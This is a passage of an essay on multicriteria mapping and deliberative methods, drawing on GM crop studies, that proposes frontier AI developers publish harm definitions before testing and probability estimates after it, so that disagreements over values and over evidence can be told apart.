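The researchers start by defining a few core options, which every participant assesses so that the results are comparable. Participants can add their own options. They then choose up to about a dozen criteria, the practical limit. A criterion can be anything that makes one option better than another, such as cost or public health. Participants have to apply each criterion to every option, so nobody can apply a demanding standard only to the option they dislike.

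Next, participants score each option twice under each criterion, once under pessimistic assumptions and once under optimistic ones. The gap between the scores may reflect missing information, or it may reflect circumstances, such as whether people will follow the rules. The interviewer writes down the reasons.

Participants then weight the criteria, for instance by dividing 100 points among them. Each weight measures how much the difference between the best and worst options on that criterion matters. Someone who cares far more about health than about cost might therefore give cost more weight if the options barely differ in their effects on health but one is ten times as expensive as another.

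Software multiplies each score by its criterion's weight and adds up the results, once for the pessimistic scores and once for the optimistic ones, which gives each option a range. Participants look at the ranges and can go back to any earlier step if they think they forgot or misjudged something.

Suppose two people are comparing two options for a new AI model: releasing it to everyone or only to vetted users. They score each option on safety and benefits, on a scale where 100 is best, and agree on every score. But the first person gives safety a weight of 20 and benefits a weight of 80, and the second person does the reverse.

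| | Release to everyone | Vetted users only |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety scores** | 0 to 40 | 70 to 100 |
| **Benefit scores** | 80 to 100 | 0 to 30 |
| **First person's result** | 64 to 88 | 14 to 44 |
| **Second person's result** | 16 to 52 | 56 to 86 |

The width of each range reflects uncertainty, while the difference between the last two rows comes entirely from the weights. Better evidence might narrow the ranges, but for any values within them, the first person prefers a general release and the second prefers release to vetted users.

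In practice, interviews do not cleanly separate uncertainty from ambiguity. Coburn and colleagues treat scores as technical judgements and weights as subjective values, but say that scores also express personal values, since a pound is worth less to a millionaire than to someone who has only a hundred. Their software also produces an "ambiguity" chart, which shows how far participants' scores differ for any reason. If one engineer is sure that a safety filter will work and another is sure that it will fail, the chart will show high ambiguity, even though testing the filter could settle the matter. An analyst has to identify the kind of disagreement from the interviewer's notes, which Coburn and colleagues consider at least as important as the numbers.

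The method may also leave out unlikely catastrophes. Participants base their two scores on what they think is reasonably likely, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of an epidemic might not affect even the pessimistic score. To make sure such a risk counted, they would have to treat rare disasters as a separate criterion.

### Twelve views of a GM crop

Stirling and Mayer (2001), in *A Novel Approach to the Appraisal of Technological Risk*, tried the method on genetically modified oilseed rape in 1998 and 1999, when the British dispute was most heated. The food company Unilever paid for the study, but a panel drawn from opposing sides oversaw it, and Mayer worked for GeneWatch UK, an organisation concerned about genetic modification. According to the University of Sussex's *Multicriteria Mapping*, the 12 participants were leading figures from GM companies, government bodies, scientific advisory committees,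 universities and environmental organisations.

The participants all assessed six options: organic farming, conventional intensive farming, integrated pest management (which combines several methods to reduce spraying), and GM crops under three sets of rules. Together they added 18 more options and defined 117 criteria. Official assessments left out some of every participant's criteria, including those of participants from government and industry.

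The participants disagreed mostly over which issues to include, how to frame them and how to measure the options' performance. Different weights explained only part of the disagreement, and different views of the technical uncertainties were not the main reason for it. Levidow found the same in the official files, where governments agreed that weeds might become resistant but disagreed about whether this was an environmental matter. A regulator who asks people only to weight the items on an official list will therefore miss much of what divides them.

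The results were less polarised than the public debate. One participant from the biotechnology industry rated organic farming as highly as any GM option. One opponent of GM crops conceded that some GM options, at their best, might do as well as some alternatives at their worst. Voluntary rules for GM crops were government policy at the time, but only the government's advisers preferred them to statutory ones.

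Organic farming also tended to do best overall, though not for everyone. Because Stirling and Mayer chose 12 people to cover the range of opinion, the results cannot show how common each opinion is or whether the public favours organic farming. A different 12 might have produced a different overall pattern, but each person's results would still have shown what that person's preference depended on.

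### Panels, debates and surveys

Stirling and Mayer interviewed only specialists, but a related method, deliberative mapping, also includes members of the public. The STEPS Centre's *Methods vignettes* explains that citizens and specialists compare the same kinds of options in parallel and meet during the process to discuss them.

In the London borough of Camden, four panels of 12 people used this method to compare ways of dealing with a shortage of kidneys for transplant. The participants had varied backgrounds and no prior knowledge of the subject, and they worked on it over a few weeks. They disagreed widely, but the University of Sussex reports that some policies still performed clearly better than others. In 2012 a team at the University of East Anglia applied the method to proposals for engineering the climate. Measures to reduce greenhouse gas emissions consistently outperformed these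 proposals, despite the participants' different perspectives.

People with different values can therefore reach the same verdict, and a map of their reasons helps show whether the agreement is spurious. If everyone in Mongin's example had recorded what effect they expected the bridge to have and whether they wanted that effect, the official would have seen that they supported the bridge for opposite reasons.

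Britain held a much larger public debate about GM crops in 2003. Anyone could attend a local meeting or fill in a questionnaire, and about 37,000 people did the latter. Because people with strong views were the most likely to volunteer, the organisers also recruited 77 people who had taken no part in the dispute. They met in small groups, spent two weeks learning about the subject and then met again. They were less hostile to GM crops than the volunteers, but their worries about the risks tended to increase as they learned more.

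The debate brought out objections that went beyond safety. Mayer and Stirling write in *Response to Derek Burke and others from Andy Stirling and Sue Mayer* (2004) that the debate revealed serious concerns about the scope of official risk assessment and how little anyone had examined the purpose of GM crops. But the debate settled nothing by itself, because the government remained free to decide. In 2004 the government accepted GM maize subject to conditions.

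Surveys can show how common each view is, which a panel of 12 cannot, but simply asking whether people support something reveals little about their reasons. Stirling and Mayer quote European research in which people enthusiastic about GM food tended to trust the food industry and believe in free markets. Those who rejected it had less confidence in the industry and were more likely to see nature as fragile. Trust bears on p because it is partly a prediction about how companies will behave, but a belief in free markets may be partly a judgement about what matters, so it may bear on v. Someone who only answers "oppose" could have either kind of reason.

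A survey about acceptable AI risk has the same problem if it asks, for example, whether people would accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of an AI disaster each year. One person may imagine 60 deaths and another the end of civilisation, and some may not believe the probability. The survey could instead ask which is worse, an attack that kills 60 people or a secret campaign that decides a national election. Researchers could then learn about v from the answers without anyone having to estimate p. But even a perfect survey would only supply rankings, and Arrow's theorem shows that no neutral method can combine every possible set of rankings.

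### Who should set AI thresholds?

In the autumn 2024 survey by Schuett and colleagues, experts rated each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The proposal that companies alone should set thresholds had the lowest average rating of the 98 statements.

| Who should set thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Companies alone | −1.43 |
| Companies alone for now, governments later | −1.03 |
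| Governments alone | −0.42 |

The experts' main worry was conflicts of interest. The statement that these can influence how thresholds are set averaged 1.54, the second highest in the survey.

The survey's respondents seem to have been less keen on asking the public. The charts appear to list answers in order of support, and panels of stakeholders come first among those who might set thresholds. Among six possible sources of advice, academic and research institutions come first and the public comes last, just behind AI companies. People's preferences also come last among nine ways to justify a threshold. Most people have no special ability to estimate probabilities, but that alone doesn't justify ranking them last, because a threshold also depends on what counts as harm.

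Schuett and colleagues also ran an online consultation open to everyone. Only 45 people took part, and at least three of them had also answered the expert survey. Twelve participants stressed the importance of expert assessment, and eight stressed the importance of consulting the public.

In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, share the experts' general view that several groups should set thresholds together. They want government, academia and civil society to help choose the thresholds as well as check whether a model has crossed them. They point out that food and medicine regulators do not let manufacturers be the sole judges of safety. They also doubt that the industry's joint bodies are independent, since the leading developers provide nearly all their funding.

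Newman and colleagues recommend safety margins, along with specific thresholds for eight kinds of risk. Four of these (weapons, cyberattacks, model autonomy and manipulation) resemble the four risks that the EU's Code requires companies to assess. Company frameworks mostly leave out the other four, which are deception, toxicity, discrimination and socioeconomic disruption. Newman and colleagues may not be typical of the public either, but their list shows how much the risks included can depend on who writes the list.

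### Laws and red lines

Legislators can end a dispute about definitions in a way that a panel cannot, because the law binds companies that disagree with it. California's floor of 50 deaths or serious injuries applies to companies that would have preferred 1,000 as well as those that would have preferred ten. New York lowered its floor from 100 to 50 without anyone having to prove that 50 was correct. A legislature can also revise the number after an election, which is reasonable for a question that has no factual answer.

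However, a law cannot settle the probabilities, and imposing a single definition of harm does not persuade those who disagree with it. In 2015, the EU avoided imposing one answer on GM cultivation by letting member states opt out. That would be harder with AI, because a country that banned a dangerous model could still be attacked by someone using it elsewhere.

A red line is a stricter kind of rule. Schuett and colleagues used the term in their survey for a model ability that is unacceptable whatever safeguards the company adds, although other people use it more loosely. Jackson and colleagues trace the idea to the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which ban the weapons entirely instead of managing the risk. The EU AI Act likewise bans some uses of AI. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign that began in September 2025, asked governments to agree on international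 prohibitions by the end of 2026. According to Jackson and colleagues, it calls for clear and verifiable limits for "universally unacceptable risks".

People who apply a red line don't have to decide how many dollars one death is worth, but they do have to decide what evidence shows that a model has crossed the line. If a treaty banned models that can copy themselves to other computers without permission, inspectors could disagree about whether one success in 100 attempts, with help, showed that a model had that ability.

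Red lines also work best where people already agree about harm. Almost every government could support a ban on letting an AI system launch nuclear weapons by itself. A ban on overly persuasive AI would reopen the argument about whether a changed vote is a harm, so a campaign that insisted on universal agreement would have to leave that ban out. A short list of red lines may therefore be valuable and still do little to settle disputes over manipulation, discrimination or the balance of power.

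Multicriteria mapping can record a red line that only some people accept. Participants can reject an option on principle, however well it scores on other criteria, and the chart then marks it as ruled out. Coburn and colleagues defend this against economists who think it irrational to refuse all trade-offs. They compare such a refusal to the order of words in a dictionary, where words beginning with A come before words beginning with B, whatever letters follow. Participants can also set a minimum, for example by rejecting any option that falls below a certain level of public health but accepting trade-offs above it.

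### Publishing values and probabilities separately

These methods suggest a modest procedure for frontier AI, although none of the researchers discussed here proposes it in this form. Before testing a model, a developer would publish the outcomes it counts as harm, the severity floor and the baseline. After the tests, it would publish a separate probability for each outcome. It would then show whether the model passes under several valuations, including some that the developer rejects.

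The definitions have to come first, because a developer that already knew the test results could choose definitions that suited them.

Stirling and colleagues support a similar division of labour in their work on synthetic biology. They think the public can help choose what an assessment is meant to protect. They think it can also help decide how bad a given change would be, though this is harder to organise. They see much less room for the public in calculating probabilities, which takes specialist training.

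In an invented example, a developer makes three estimates for the coming year: a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people, a 2% chance of a cyberattack that costs $500 million, and a 1% chance of a secret campaign that decides a national election. The limit is 2.5 units, where one unit is as bad as one death. The first valuation counts only deaths. The second also counts every $10 million of damage as one unit. The third adds the election, which it counts as 100 units. The last column shows the results if every probability is twice the developer's estimate.

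| What counts as harm | Developer's probabilities | Probabilities doubled |
|---|---|---|
| **Deaths** | 1: pass | 2: pass |
| **Deaths and money** | 2: pass | 4: fail |
| **Deaths, money and elections** | 3: fail | 6: fail |

A person who counts only deaths would accept the model in both columns, and a person who also counts elections would reject it in both. Neither needs better estimates unless the true probabilities lie outside this range. For someone who counts deaths and money but not elections, the verdict depends on the probabilities, so more testing would be worthwhile. If the developer published only the word "pass", none of these people could tell whether their disagreement with the developer was about evidence.

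A different baseline would also change the probabilities, so the developer might need one set of estimates relative to the AI models of 2023 and another relative to those now on the market. People who object to any risk of a rigged election would need a separate row that marked the model as ruled out.

Stirling and Mayer's study suggests that a table that varies only the severities will miss much of the disagreement if people differ mainly over which issues to include. Outsiders would need a chance to propose outcomes before the tests, and the developer would have to estimate the probability of each one or explain why it could not. A developer could also choose only severities under which its model passed. Readers could correct this by putting their own severities into the sum, but only for outcomes with published probabilities.

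### Delay, capture and competence

The GM crop study took two researchers about six months of work in total, spread over 15 months. Many AI models would be out of date before a study that long finished. But people's values usually change more slowly than models do, so a panel could review the list of outcomes and the valuations once a year. The developer could combine these with new probabilities for each new model, and the panel would need an extra meeting only if a model might cause a harm the panel had not considered.

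Stirling and colleagues add that leaving people out can be costly. They cite a company's plan to release genetically engineered mosquitoes in the Florida Keys, which met immediate opposition after the company failed to engage the public successfully. They do not show that earlier consultation would have won the residents over. It might only have revealed their opposition sooner, though the company could have saved money by learning of it before making detailed plans.

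Organised groups may take over a consultation because they have the time and money to attend. The 45 people who responded to the consultation on AI thresholds were not a cross-section of the public, and a company could easily have sent that many employees. Selecting participants at random makes a takeover harder, and so does mapping each viewpoint separately, because ten extra lobbyists with the same opinion do not change anyone else's results. They could still change an average, so an organiser who combines the results has to guard against this.

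Participants can also manipulate their own scores. For example, someone who wants a model released might rate it as safer than they think it is. Coburn and colleagues tell interviewers to allow this, but to ask for reasons and record them. This is fair to participants who have honestly changed their minds, but a determined lobbyist may succeed, at least until someone compares the reasons with the evidence.

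Critics of public engagement also say that most people know too little. Stirling and Mayer's 2004 article replies to Derek Burke, who had blamed campaigners and newspapers for misleading the public about GM crops. They cite research in which people were critical of the media and thought environmental groups were biased too. People valued these groups mainly for raising questions that companies and governments did not. Stirling similarly argues that people who can't follow experts on the technical details may still understand how powerful institutions behave.

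These replies are more convincing about values than about probabilities. A person who distrusts biotechnology companies may have good reasons and still be wrong about how far pollen travels. People also cannot judge how bad an outcome would be unless they understand it, so a panel asked about "large-scale manipulation" would first need a precise description of it. The Camden panels show that people can learn enough in a few weeks to take part in such an exercise, but 48 people who volunteer that much time may not be typical of their neighbours.

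Reaching everyone affected is harder still. Stirling and colleagues discuss gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population and could affect mosquitoes across sub-Saharan Africa. Consulting so many different people with a stake in the decision could be very expensive. A general-purpose AI model has an even wider reach, so any panel would leave out most of those affected. An open list of outcomes would let some of them object later, if they knew it existed.

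### When a release decision is due

Mapping disagreement does not determine whether a company should release a model. EJOLT's *Guide to MCE*, written for environmental justice organisations, acknowledges that multicriteria mapping may not produce a clear result. Stirling accepts this and opposes forcing participants to agree on a recommendation. He expects that officials will still make decisions but will be more honest about the political choices involved.

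The decision is easy if the map shows that the model gets the same verdict, pass or fail, under every proposed valuation. If the verdicts differ, somebody needs the authority to choose between them. Requiring the model to pass under every valuation would give the strictest participant a veto. A majority rule would reward groups for submitting several slightly different versions of the same opinion.

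A legislature could avoid both problems by choosing one valuation in advance, or by telling a regulator to choose one and give reasons. In the example, a regulator that counted deaths and money but not elections would approve the model if it accepted the developer's probabilities. People who cared about elections would still object, but they would know that the regulator had overruled their values and that more laboratory tests would not help them, so they could take their case to the legislature.
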